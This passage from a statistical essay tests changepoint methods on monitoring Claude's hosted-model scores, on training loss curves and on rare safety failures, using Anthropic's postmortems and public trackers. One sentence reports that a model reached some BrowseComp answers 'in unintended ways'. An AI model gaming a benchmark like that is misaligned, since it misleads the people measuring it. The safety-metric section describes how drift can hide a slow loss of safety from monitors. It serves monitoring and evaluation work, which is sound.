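A fit to real scores would also need to allow for jumps, which otherwise distort the estimates of noise and drift. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked for 18 months how well GPT models predicted a property of materials. One model's average error changed sharply in a single day in November 2024, when OpenAI changed the endpoint.

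## Were known regressions caught by score monitoring?

A changepoint in a hosted model's scores is hard to verify because providers seldom announce what they changed. Anthropic is a partial exception. It has published detailed accounts of faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025 and in March and April 2026, and it confirmed a shorter fault in January 2026. In both longer episodes, user complaints led Anthropic to the faults, while its own tests at first showed nothing wrong. In January, a public tracker reported a fall in scores at about the time of the fault, but the fault was probably too brief to explain most of the fall.

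### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the 2025 complaints to three separate faults. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and completed the rollout on its own platforms and Google's Vertex AI by 16 September. The rollout on Amazon's Bedrock was still under way when Anthropic published its account.

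The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. A wrong server setting occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't fit, which could put Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. New code for choosing tokens also exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration.

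Some of these faults were too short for a changepoint test on daily scores. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a status notice saying that Opus 4.1 had been worse on some requests for 56.5 hours. A daily test would produce two or three scores in that time. A retrospective search over a year needs two changepoints to fit such a dip, one down and one up, and each adds a penalty of 11.8. In the hypothetical monitor with 7 points of noise, two scores that are d points low can reduce the total cost by about 2d²/49. The dip therefore has to be about 24 points deep to offset the combined penalty of 23.6, or about 20 points deep if there are three low scores.

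### How a partial fault gets diluted

The routing error lasted longer, but most requests never encountered it. An average score falls only in proportion to the share of tests that do:

fall in the average = share affected × fall among those affected

Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted answers were, so the table shows two cases for a test with a normal pass rate of 58%. In the first, the pass rate on the affected tasks falls by 20 points. In the second, which is the extreme case, all the affected tasks fail. The last column gives the number of independent tests needed to detect the fall 80% of the time, if the team knows the normal pass rate exactly.

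| Share affected | Fall among those affected | Fall in the average | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 20 points | 0.16 points | 750,000 |
| 0.8% | 58 points | 0.46 points | 89,000 |
| 16% | 20 points | 3.2 points | 1,900 |
| 16% | 58 points | 9.3 points | 220 |
| 100% | 20 points | 20 points | 48 |

When the share of misrouted tasks is 20 times smaller, the team needs 400 times as many tests to detect the effect. No realistic benchmark would have revealed the routing error in the first three weeks of August. Even if tasks were misrouted at the worst hour's rate and every misrouted task failed, the average score would fall by 9.3 points, and that drop would have to last a week after a known date for the hypothetical monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

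When a monitor runs only 50 tasks a day, the fault may not affect any of them. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the original one. If each task stays on one server and 0.8% of tasks go to the wrong one, then on about two days in three none of the 50 tasks is misrouted. The fault would have affected even fewer tasks run through Bedrock, where the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%.

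About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Because of the sticky routing, some of them got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. An average over all requests hides that difference, but complaints come from the users with the worst experience.

A team could test each group of servers separately, so that results from unaffected servers don't mask the fault. As the last row of the table shows, 48 tests on the misconfigured servers would then be enough to detect a 20-point fall. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors of this kind.

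### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, engineers spot-checked the change, and small groups of users tried it. Anthropic says these evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a syntax error may see the error message and correct it. The task still passes, so the pass rate barely changes, even though the user's session was slower and messier.

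Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults appeared. When complaints spiked on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them to that day's change in traffic balancing, because the change seemed routine.

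Anthropic added a direct test for unexpected characters in the output to catch the corrupted characters. This can work better than tracking a pass rate because Thai script is normally very rare in answers to English questions, so even a few cases are evidence of a problem.

### The January 2026 alarm

Marginlab built a public tracker in response to Anthropic's account. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software engineering problems. At the end of January 2026, it showed a pass rate of 54% over the previous month, based on 655 runs, which was 4.1 points below the baseline of 58%. Marginlab labeled the drop statistically significant.

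In a Hacker News discussion of the result, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, wrote that a fault introduced on 26 January had affected the *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools. Anthropic removed it on 28 January. Whether the fall was statistically significant is a separate question from what caused it, so the fault does not by itself confirm the alarm.

If the baseline of 58% is exact and the runs are independent, a fall over 655 runs has to exceed 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42/655), or 3.8 points, to be significant at the 5% level. The observed fall is just above this threshold. If a fifth of each day's error carries over to the next day, the threshold rises by a factor of √1.5, to 4.6 points, and the fall is no longer significant.

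The baseline is also uncertain. One commenter pointed out that Marginlab seemed to count the uncertainty in only one of the two scores, when the test should use the uncertainty of their difference. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, the limit for independent runs would be 5.3 points.

| Assumptions | Fall needed for significance |
|---|---|
| Fresh tasks, independent errors, exact baseline | 3.8 points |
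| The same, but φ = 0.2 | 4.6 points |
| Fresh tasks, independent errors, baseline from another 655 runs | 5.3 points |
| Same 50 tasks every day, independent errors, baseline from another 655 runs | 3.3 points |

The last row favors Marginlab. Reusing the same 50 tasks every day would reduce the noise. With the mix of stable and unstable tasks in the earlier example, the limit would be 3.3 points and the fall would exceed it. Whether the fall exceeds the limit therefore depends on details that can't be worked out from a pass rate and a number of runs.

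Marginlab also tested daily, weekly and monthly results, which raised the chance of a false alarm. Another commenter asked why the graph began on 8 January and whether that day had been unusually good. A baseline that is too high by chance makes later, ordinary scores look like a regression. One reply was that Marginlab had only just begun testing. That would rule out cherry-picking but also mean the baseline came from very little data.

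### Can a two-day fault explain a month's fall?

The fault could have affected at most three daily tests, or 150 of the 655 runs. To lower the average of all 655 by 4.1 points, those three tests would have had to average about 40%, which is 18 points below the baseline. If the fault affected only two tests, they would have had to average 27 points below the baseline.

Falls that large should have been obvious in the daily results, where Marginlab's threshold was 14 points. The actual daily fall seems to have been smaller, since one commenter compared the 58% baseline with a score of 50%, apparently the latest daily result. Three days at 50% would lower the average of all runs by 1.8 points, less than half the observed fall.

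The other 505 runs would then have averaged about 2.9 points below the baseline. Chance alone would often produce a gap of that size. The fault may well have contributed to the alarm, but some combination of chance, a high baseline and an unidentified earlier problem must explain the rest. One user replied that the trouble had started before 26 January.

A recovery after the fix would have been useful evidence, but there was little time to measure one before the tracker changed models. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes Marginlab as saying that it always uses the latest version of Claude Code and the best available model. Opus 4.6 had replaced Opus 4.5 by 9 February, which left at most 12 days, or 600 runs, after the fix. With fresh tasks, comparing those runs with the earlier 655 would detect a full recovery of 4.1 points only about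 three times in ten.

A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark that SWE-Bench-Pro builds on, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the results. Running them five times a day would reduce the daily noise from 4.2 points to about 0.8, assuming the same mix of stable and unstable tasks as before, but would require 30 times as many task runs.

Marginlab later published thresholds of 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. At a pass rate near 50%, sampling noise in the new score alone gives limits of 13.9, 5.2 and 2.6 points. The published thresholds therefore still seem not to account for error in the baseline, correlated noise or drift.

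### Three product changes in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints of March and April 2026 to three product changes and says the model's API was unaffected. Some of these changes would have been much easier to detect with a benchmark than others.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, so the model spent less time thinking before it answered. A changepoint test suits this kind of change because it happened on one day, affected most users and lasted until 7 April. Anthropic already knew from internal tests that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter, but it underestimated how much users would mind the loss in intelligence.

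On 6 April, StanAngeloff noted in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that Marginlab's tracker was reporting "Nominal". That reading is consistent with users' complaints. With 50 fresh tasks a day and no drift, comparing the weeks before and after 4 March would detect a fall of about five points 80% of the time. Reusing the same tasks might lower the detectable fall to a little over three points. A slight loss could easily be smaller than either figure. Users can also care about things a pass rate doesn't measure, such as how often they have to correct the agent.

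On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the deletion to repeat at every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier decisions, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

A benchmark that starts a new session for each task and works through it without a long pause never triggers this bug, so running it more times would not have helped. To catch the bug, a team would need tasks that include a long pause. The bug affected a large share of some users' prompts. Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 idle sessions open at the time, and he estimates that he sent more prompts to such sessions than to new ones.

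Anthropic had trouble reproducing the bug too. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed its reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and an internal experiment complicated the tests. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. During the investigation, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

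If 3% means three percentage points, a tracker running 50 fresh tasks a day would have had only about a 14% chance of detecting the fall from four days of scores, even with an exact baseline. The new instruction also arrived on the same day as a better model, Opus 4.7. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* gives a median daily pass rate on SWE-Bench-Pro of about 54% for the first two weeks of Opus 4.6 and 65% for the first two weeks of Opus 4.7. Brown sells access to competing models, which is a reason for some caution about the figures, but a rise of close to 11 points would hide a three-point fall, and a changepoint test would have reported an improvement.

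### An audit of one user's sessions

Other evidence came from logs of real work. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 Claude Code sessions between 30 January and 1 April. (According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo published the audit on GitHub.) Its measures included the number of files Claude read per edit, which could reveal careless work even if the task eventually succeeded.

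The ratio fell from 6.6 in the first two weeks to 2.0 after 8 March. The weekly values, starting with the week of 26 January, were 21.8, 6.3, 5.2, 2.8, 3.2, 2.5, 2.2, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.6. A single step fitted to their logarithms falls between the weeks of 9 and 16 February, but a steady decline fits slightly better. Either way, much of the fall came before Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March, so the three changes in Anthropic's account can't explain all of it.

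Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, suggested another possible cause, a change on 9 February that let Opus 4.6 set its own thinking time in Claude Code. That date fits the audit much better. The audit's author replied that the problem persisted even with this feature turned off and effort set to the maximum.

The user's work changed over the same period. The user went from running one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project in February to running five to ten or more across ten projects in March. Logged requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The audit's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first two weeks, compared with about 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. New projects and many parallel agents could change the ratio even if the model stayed the same. Most of the January logs were missing, so there is no long record of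 normal behavior for comparison.

Another of the audit's measures shows how a new instrument can create a changepoint. The user wrote a script that detected phrases such as "good stopping point" and made Claude continue working. The audit counts 173 triggers in the 17 days after 8 March and zero before then. But the user built the script in response to the problem, adding each phrase after a specific incident, so the earlier zero doesn't measure how often Claude had used those phrases.

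The audit also estimated that Claude's reasoning had become about two-thirds shorter by late February. From early March, the reasoning no longer appeared in the logs, and the audit treated this as part of the regression. Cherny replied that Anthropic had only stopped displaying it. The length estimates don't depend on the displayed text alone, since they use another log field that correlated closely with length while both were available, but that correlation may not have held after the change.

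The audit is good evidence that this user's sessions changed, but weaker evidence of why they changed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the report, and its confident explanations go well beyond the evidence in the logs. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't verify all of the audit's claims, although it describes similar symptoms.

### How the causes were confirmed

No changepoint test established the cause of any of these faults. The table summarizes the evidence Anthropic gave.

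| Fault | Active | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | From 5 August 2025; fixed in stages from 4 September | Counts of requests sent to the wrong servers |
| Corrupted characters | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Visible errors traced to a server setting, which Anthropic rolled back |
| Compiler bug | From 25 or 26 August 2025; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Reproduced in a short test program |
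| January harness fault | 26 to 28 January 2026 | Anthropic's statement and a rollback, with no published effect on scores |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | A known change, with a slight loss in internal tests |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Bug found in the code |
| Word limits | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Removing the instruction in a controlled test |

The evidence for the word limits comes from an *ablation*, in which Anthropic removed individual lines of Claude Code's instructions, kept everything else the same, and compared the results. This separates the effect of an instruction from that of a new model released on the same day, which isn't possible with a series of daily scores alone. The 3% figure comes from only one of several evaluations, and Anthropic doesn't give its sample size, so chance may have exaggerated it. But it appeared for both Opus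 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes it less likely to be pure chance.

A *rollback*, which restores the earlier version, is usually weaker evidence because other things may change at the same time. It is more persuasive if the scores recover on the rollback date, because the team knows that date in advance. The rollback also has to be complete. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user still found the word-limit instructions in Claude Code after Anthropic said it had removed them.

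Reproducing a fault can provide the most direct evidence, but intermittent faults are hard to reproduce. The compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning debugging tools on or off could make it appear or disappear. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and relied on user reports consistent with it on Opus 3. The company never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code for that model anyway.

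Logs can also rule out a suspected cause. After reading five transcripts from a user who had complained, bcherny found that every request had used high effort, so the lower default could not have caused the problem. The model had done no visible reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, which pointed to the feature that lets the model decide how long to think. That feature is not among the three causes in Anthropic's later account.

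Even a correct changepoint date can point to the wrong code. In 2025, the largest increase in misrouted requests came on 29 August, when a traffic change exposed more users to a routing error that was already more than three weeks old. The compiler bug was older still. A workaround from December 2024 hid it until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

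Frequent releases make it easy to find a false explanation for an alarm. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on 10 April 2026 to 2.1.116 on 20 April, and Anthropic's changelog lists many separate fixes under a single version. Almost any false alarm in that period would have fallen close to a release with a plausible fault. A match between an alarm and a known fault is therefore weak evidence unless the fault's size and duration also fit.

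### Steps that come from the test

A score can also jump because something other than the model changed, such as the harness. *Terminal Bench leaderboard rankings* found that Opus 4.5's results spanned 15 points across four harnesses. Marginlab deliberately updates both the harness and the model to measure what users get, so a single series of scores can't show which of them caused a jump. Running the new model in the old harness, and the old model in the new one, would help separate their effects.

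A score can also drop because the tasks changed. In April 2026, a widely shared comparison appeared to show Opus 4.6 falling sharply on BridgeBench. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* reports that the researcher Paul Calcraft rebutted it, noting that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that drop came from a single result.

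Changes in grading usually cause smaller steps. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered a score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73% without running the model again. An improved check had found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways, and Anthropic marked them as wrong. The same change to a monitor's grader would appear as a small regression even though the model hadn't changed.

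Sometimes a different model answers part of the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safety filters sent some prompts intended for Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, the switch appeared only in a separate log entry, not in the answer. If Anthropic made those filters stricter, Fable 5's measured score could fall even though the model had not changed. Comparing scores with a reference model might not expose this, because the filters might treat its requests differently, but checking the log would.

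## Does the method work on training loss curves?

A training run produces far more data than a daily monitor because the software records the loss at every *step*, or update of the model's weights. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, trained for 450,000 steps. There appears to be no published test of DeCAFS on a loss curve, and its assumptions fit such curves badly. It could still be useful after a team removes the trend and deals with brief spikes.

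### Trend, noise and planned breaks

The largest K2-Horizon model trained in two phases on different mixes of data. In the second phase, its loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps, reached 1.01 by step 50,000 and ended at 0.98 after 240,000 steps. A method that assumes a constant level between jumps must approximate this decline with a staircase. One of the report's examples implies that the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.012. With independent noise of that size, the best staircase for the last 190,000 steps has roughly 20 false changepoints, although the loss fell by only 0.03.

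DeCAFS can treat the decline in loss as drift, but its model makes upward and downward drift steps equally likely, and it uses one value of σ_η for the whole run. The loss fell about 11 times as fast per step before step 50,000 as after it, so a σ_η large enough for the early decline makes the test needlessly insensitive later.

The size of the noise changes too. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the *gradient norm*, which measures how steeply the loss on a batch of text changes as the weights change. If its average falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during training, a value of 0.9 is ordinary at first but extreme later. DeCAFS keeps σ_ν fixed, so it would tend to report false jumps where the noise is larger than assumed and miss real ones where it is smaller.

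Errors in the loss can also carry over from one step to the next. Each step changes the weights only slightly, so if one update makes the model worse, the next few losses will probably be high as well. The order of the data has a similar effect if related texts come close together.

Some jumps in the loss come from planned changes to training. Between the two phases of the K2-Horizon run, the loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 because the team changed the data, reset the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and restarted the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from near zero. This is a real changepoint but not a regression. *COPUS* (2026) describes brief spikes when a team increases the batch size. The learning rate rises immediately, but the optimizer scales its updates by a running average of past gradients, which takes a few steps to catch up. A team that logs such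 changes can start a new segment at each one.

### Spikes, steps, slopes and divergence

A *spike* is a sudden rise in the loss that soon reverses. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower benchmark scores almost to the level of random guessing.

DeCAFS has no term for an isolated outlier, so it needs two changepoints to fit a spike. In the first phase of the K2-Horizon run, which had 210,000 steps, the default penalty would be 24.5 per changepoint, or 49 for the pair. Treating a one-step spike as independent noise adds the square of its height in standard deviations to the total that DeCAFS minimizes, so any spike higher than seven standard deviations becomes two changepoints. That phase had 83 spikes on the path that led to the final model, with a median height of about 17 standard deviations. At least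 half of them would therefore become two changepoints each, and DeCAFS would report more than 80 changepoints for spikes alone.

DeCAFS is designed to find a lasting step up in the loss, which needs only one changepoint. If the loss only starts to fall more slowly, DeCAFS will usually treat the change of slope as drift and report no changepoint. If σ_η is very small, it will instead split the new slope into steps.

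In a *divergence*, the loss rises and doesn't recover. The rise can begin so gradually that DeCAFS would treat it as drift at first. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, studied late divergences that they call "time-bomb spikes". Two of their models had almost the same loss for most of training, until the one with the higher learning rate began to worsen steadily. The cause was rounding error in the model's last layer. Lower numerical precision made the failure happen earlier, while 32-bit precision prevented it in runs of the same length. The rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure, so it may give an earlier warning than the loss, but a usable alarm would also need a known false-alarm rate.

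### Making the test ignore outliers

Romano and colleagues ran DeCAFS on the borehole data with the outliers removed. A team watching a live run can't remove outliers by hand, but it can change how the test measures errors so that outliers affect the result less.

*Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (2016) recommends the *biweight loss*, which equals the squared error up to a cap K and stays at K beyond it. Absolute error grows more slowly than squared error but has no cap, so a sufficiently extreme outlier would still get its own segment. With the cap, merging a segment of m points into its neighbor adds at most mK to the total loss and removes one penalty β, so every segment in the best fit must be longer than β/K points.

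The squared error is capped at 6.1, which it reaches at about 2.5 standard deviations. With a penalty of 24.5 per changepoint, segments must be longer than four steps. A spike that returns to the old level must last more than eight steps, because ignoring it saves two penalties. Half of the first-phase spikes in the K2-Horizon run lasted four steps or fewer, so the cap would remove many false changepoints. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* shows that FOCuS can use the same loss on live data. Both methods still assume a constant level between changes, so the trend must be removed separately.

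### How training teams detect spikes

The *K2-Horizon* team used fixed thresholds during training. Every 30 minutes, a monitor read the last 35 minutes of losses. It restarted the run from a saved copy, or *checkpoint*, if ten losses in a row were above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. A looser rule alerted engineers if five in a row were above 0.95 and one was above 0.99. These thresholds suit a loss near 0.9. In the second phase, when the loss never averaged much below 0.98, the looser rule would have alerted engineers almost constantly unless the team had raised them.

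To count spikes afterward, the team used a score from *K2-V2* (2025), the report on its previous model:

z = (loss − rolling median) / (1.48 × rolling MAD)

The median and the MAD cover the latest 1% of training, so the score adapts to both the trend and the changing noise. A spike begins when z exceeds 5. With independent, normally distributed noise, 210,000 training steps would produce about 0.06 such values by chance, so sampling noise can't explain the 83 spikes. But the score is poor at detecting lasting shifts. Once a shift has filled half the window, the median moves to the new level and z returns to normal.

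The final loss curve omits another 184 spikes from the first phase, which occurred on stretches of training that the team later discarded. This total counts repeated attempts at the same steps separately. The team usually restarted from the latest checkpoint, but went back to an earlier one 40 times across both phases.

Replaying the same steps often reproduced a spike. Five of the six attempts that got far enough spiked at almost the same step, near 199,500. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes soon followed, and the team restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times.

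The data alone can't explain loss spikes. Two smaller K2-Horizon models were trained on the same batches at every step and had the same peak learning rate, yet one had 225 spikes and the other 30. Chen and colleagues found that skipping the batch that set off a spike only postponed the next one. Spikes also depend on the state of the weights and the optimizer, so a second spike at the same step after a restart is not independent evidence of bad data.

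### Limiting spikes before they happen

A rollback wastes computing time, so some methods adjust the gradient before it changes the model's weights. *ZClip* keeps running estimates of the gradient norm's mean and variance, in which past values count for 97% and the newest value for 3%. If a gradient norm is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, ZClip shrinks it. It reduces a norm five standard deviations above the mean to 1.25 standard deviations above, and brings more extreme norms even closer to the mean.

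Kumar and colleagues tested this on a model with a billion parameters. At a learning rate of 0.001, training had 12 loss spikes with no limit on the gradient, six with a fixed limit and none with ZClip. An older method, AutoClip, sets its limit from a percentile of all past gradient norms. It also removed every spike, and its final test loss of 2.20 was close to ZClip's 2.18. At a learning rate of 0.005, training failed with both ZClip and the fixed limit.

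If gradient norms were normally distributed, ZClip would shrink about one in 160 ordinary gradients. That false alarm rate would be far too high for a rule that triggers rollbacks, but a false alarm in ZClip only makes one update slightly smaller.

### Subtracting the trend or a reference run

The simplest way to remove a trend is to fit a line and subtract it. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) does this before running PELT, and then checks which changepoints survive higher penalties. But a loss curve bends, so subtracting a line leaves a curve that PELT could break into steps. A more flexible fit may also follow the abrupt shift, and subtracting it would then remove the shift.

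Trends can also create a signal. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) estimated the complexity of fluctuations in the *weight norm*, the overall size of a model's weights, and looked for a dip around when a model suddenly begins to generalize. With 24 of 26 settings, every model that generalized had a deeper dip than any control model. After they subtracted a linear trend from each window, this was true for none of the 26 settings.

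Comparing a training run with a reference run avoids having to guess the shape of the trend. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) found that the loss curves of small and large models nearly coincide after rescaling. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this to language models trained with matching settings, including the same amount of text per parameter. They rescaled a new model's curve to match a smaller model's over the stretch from 25% to 50% of training, then tracked the difference between the two.

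In a run with 1.8 billion parameters, the loss visibly rose only after 90% of training, even with smoothing. Comparing it with the loss of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem had begun near 60%, when the job restarted on a new allocation of computers. Bergsma and colleagues traced the problem to a numerical fault that appeared only at certain batch sizes. After they fixed it and restarted from an earlier point, the loss followed the reference closely.

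A run can depart from the reference without having a fault. In the longest runs, the larger models did so late in training because their loss improved more on the training text than on other text.

### Changes of slope and sudden gains

Some researchers model changes of slope directly, usually to date a sudden gain in ability. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits three connected straight lines to a score that rises abruptly, and takes the first bend as the moment of change. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) uses only three values at a time and picks the step t that maximizes

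f(t + Δ) − 2f(t) + f(t − Δ)

With independent noise, this combination has 2.4 times the standard deviation of a single value. Both methods return a date even if nothing sudden happened, so they can't show that a change occurred. The test of Gavioli-Akilagun and Fryzlewicz can show this, because it covers changes of slope and uses a threshold to limit false alarms.

Formal changepoint tests on model abilities have used few data points. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applied PELT to 19 checkpoints of two models, using a measure based on how well each layer represents grammar. In the smaller model, PELT found that the measure's average rose by 67% at step 256, though the timing is approximate because the previous checkpoint was at step 128. It found no change in the larger model.

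*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) used two methods to date when a model began to distinguish correct sentences from incorrect ones in 67 grammatical categories. For the nine categories that the model learned late, the CUSUM method gave an average date of step 20,367, while the other gave step 6,994. The CUSUM formula omits the usual square-root factor, so it gives too much weight to dates near the ends of the series, where one of the two averages it compares is noisy. Many of its dates do fall near the ends, at step 350 or after step 28,000 of 30,800.

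*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found that averaging the loss over all the data conceals most such gains. If a model suddenly learns something that lowers its loss by 1 on 0.1% of the text, the average falls by only 0.001. In the first 50,000 steps of the second K2-Horizon phase, the loss was already falling by about 0.0018 every 1,000 steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore warns that a smooth loss curve is no evidence against abrupt changes, and suggests testing individual abilities at every checkpoint. Averaging can also hide a sudden decline in one ability.

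### Simple thresholds or a statistical model?

Karlov and Kravatskiy compared a formal CUSUM test with a simpler rule on training logs. They trained a small image classifier and, at a known step, froze some layers, removed weights or cut the learning rate. Both methods used statistics of the weight norm. The simple rule compared the median of the latest few windows with that of the windows just before them, while CUSUM used a fixed baseline from the start of the run. The table shows results for two of these statistics.

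| Statistic and method | Changes detected | False alarms | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step-to-step change, medians | 27 of 28 | 0 of 16 | 500 updates |
| Average step-to-step change, CUSUM | 27 of 28 | 12 of 16 | 2,500 updates |
| The same, relative to overall variation, medians | 28 of 28 | 0 of 16 | 1,500 updates |
| The same, relative to overall variation, CUSUM | 28 of 28 | 4 of 16 | 1,000 updates |

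Most of CUSUM's false alarms probably come from its fixed baseline, because these statistics change during normal training. The comparison therefore supports using a baseline that updates during the run, but it doesn't show how well a test that models drift would perform.

Simple rules also did well at predicting loss spikes in small models learning arithmetic. A rule based on the roughness of the loss curve warned of all 23 spikes in advance, with 2.4 false alarms per 10,000 steps. At that rate, a run of 450,000 steps would have about 110. Spikes in large language models may also be harder to predict. In the K2-Horizon run, the gradient norm gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, and that signal may have been part of the spike.

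A statistical model adds little for large spikes, since a single loss 17 standard deviations above normal is obvious without one. It could help much more with small, lasting shifts. Suppose a team has subtracted a reliable reference curve, and the remaining noise is independent with a standard deviation of 0.012. Comparing the 1,000 training steps on each side of a given point would detect a shift of about 0.003 with 80% power, even when searching all 210,000 steps of the first phase. The K2-Horizon restart rule can't detect a shift that small, because it requires losses about 0.09 above normal. DeCAFS is also fast enough, since it can analyze a series of about 210,000 points in minutes, and the K2-Horizon monitor ran only every half hour.

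## Does the method work on safety metrics?

A training run produces hundreds of thousands of precise measurements, but a safety monitor often produces a row of zeros with an occasional 1. Standard DeCAFS doesn't suit such data, but a test based on counts does. Because DeCAFS allows for drift, it can also miss a slow loss of safety, which a fixed limit on the failure rate would catch.

### Why rare failures break the model

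Suppose a team runs 50 safety tests a day on a model that behaves unsafely in 1% of runs. The team would see no failures on 61% of days. The daily rate has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a normal distribution with the same mean would put about a quarter of days below zero.

The normal distribution's errors matter more at the high end. According to it, a day with three or more failures should happen about once in 14 years, but such days happen about five times a year. Four failures in a day are 5.0 standard deviations above average. The square of that is 24.7, slightly more than the combined penalty of 23.6 for two changepoints, so a method that assumes a constant level would report a one-day jump. Even if the model never changes, the chance of at least one such false alarm in a year is 44%.

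The variance also changes with the failure rate. If the rate doubles to 2%, the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 2.0 points, but DeCAFS keeps σ_ν fixed.

At even lower rates, the default noise estimator fails. When the rate is 0.5%, any two days have the same number of failures 64% of the time. The median absolute deviation of the differences is therefore zero, which makes the noise estimate zero too.

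Adding up the counts over several days raises the average count, and the square root of a count has a nearly constant variance once that average is above about five. The team could therefore apply DeCAFS to the square roots of ten-day totals, but this would leave only 36 points a year.

### Counting failures

It is simpler to use a distribution meant for counts. The binomial distribution gives the exact probability of x failures in n independent runs. When the failure rate p is small, the Poisson distribution is almost identical:

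P(x) = e^(−np) × (np)^x / x!

Its mean and variance are both np, so the assumed noise rises and falls with the rate. If there are x₁ failures before a date and x₂ after it, with rates r₁ and r₂ and an overall rate r, adding a changepoint improves the fit by

2 × [x₁ log(r₁/r) + x₂ log(r₂/r)]

With 10 failures in 1,000 runs before an update and 20 in 1,000 after it, the improvement is 3.4. Although the measured rate has doubled, this is below the 5% threshold of 3.84 for a date chosen in advance. PELT can use this cost because each segment's cost depends only on its own runs, but the result does not account for drift or correlation.

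The usual power calculation shows how many runs the team needs on each side to tell 1% from 2% with 80% power:

2.80² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98)/0.01² ≈ 2,300

At 50 runs a day, that is 46 days before the change and 46 after it. Searching a year of data for a change with the default penalty takes about 5,400 runs on each side. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 runs on each side, even when the date of the change is known. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 300 runs without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 1%.

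A live monitor can apply Page's rule to individual runs. A failure is twice as likely when the failure rate is 2% as when it is 1%, while a clean run is about 1% less likely, so one failure offsets about 68 clean runs. The monitor keeps a running total, adds 1 for each failure, subtracts 1/68 for each clean run and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. The table gives approximate results for 50 runs a day.

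| Total that triggers an alarm | Average run length at 1% | Delay after a rise to 2% |
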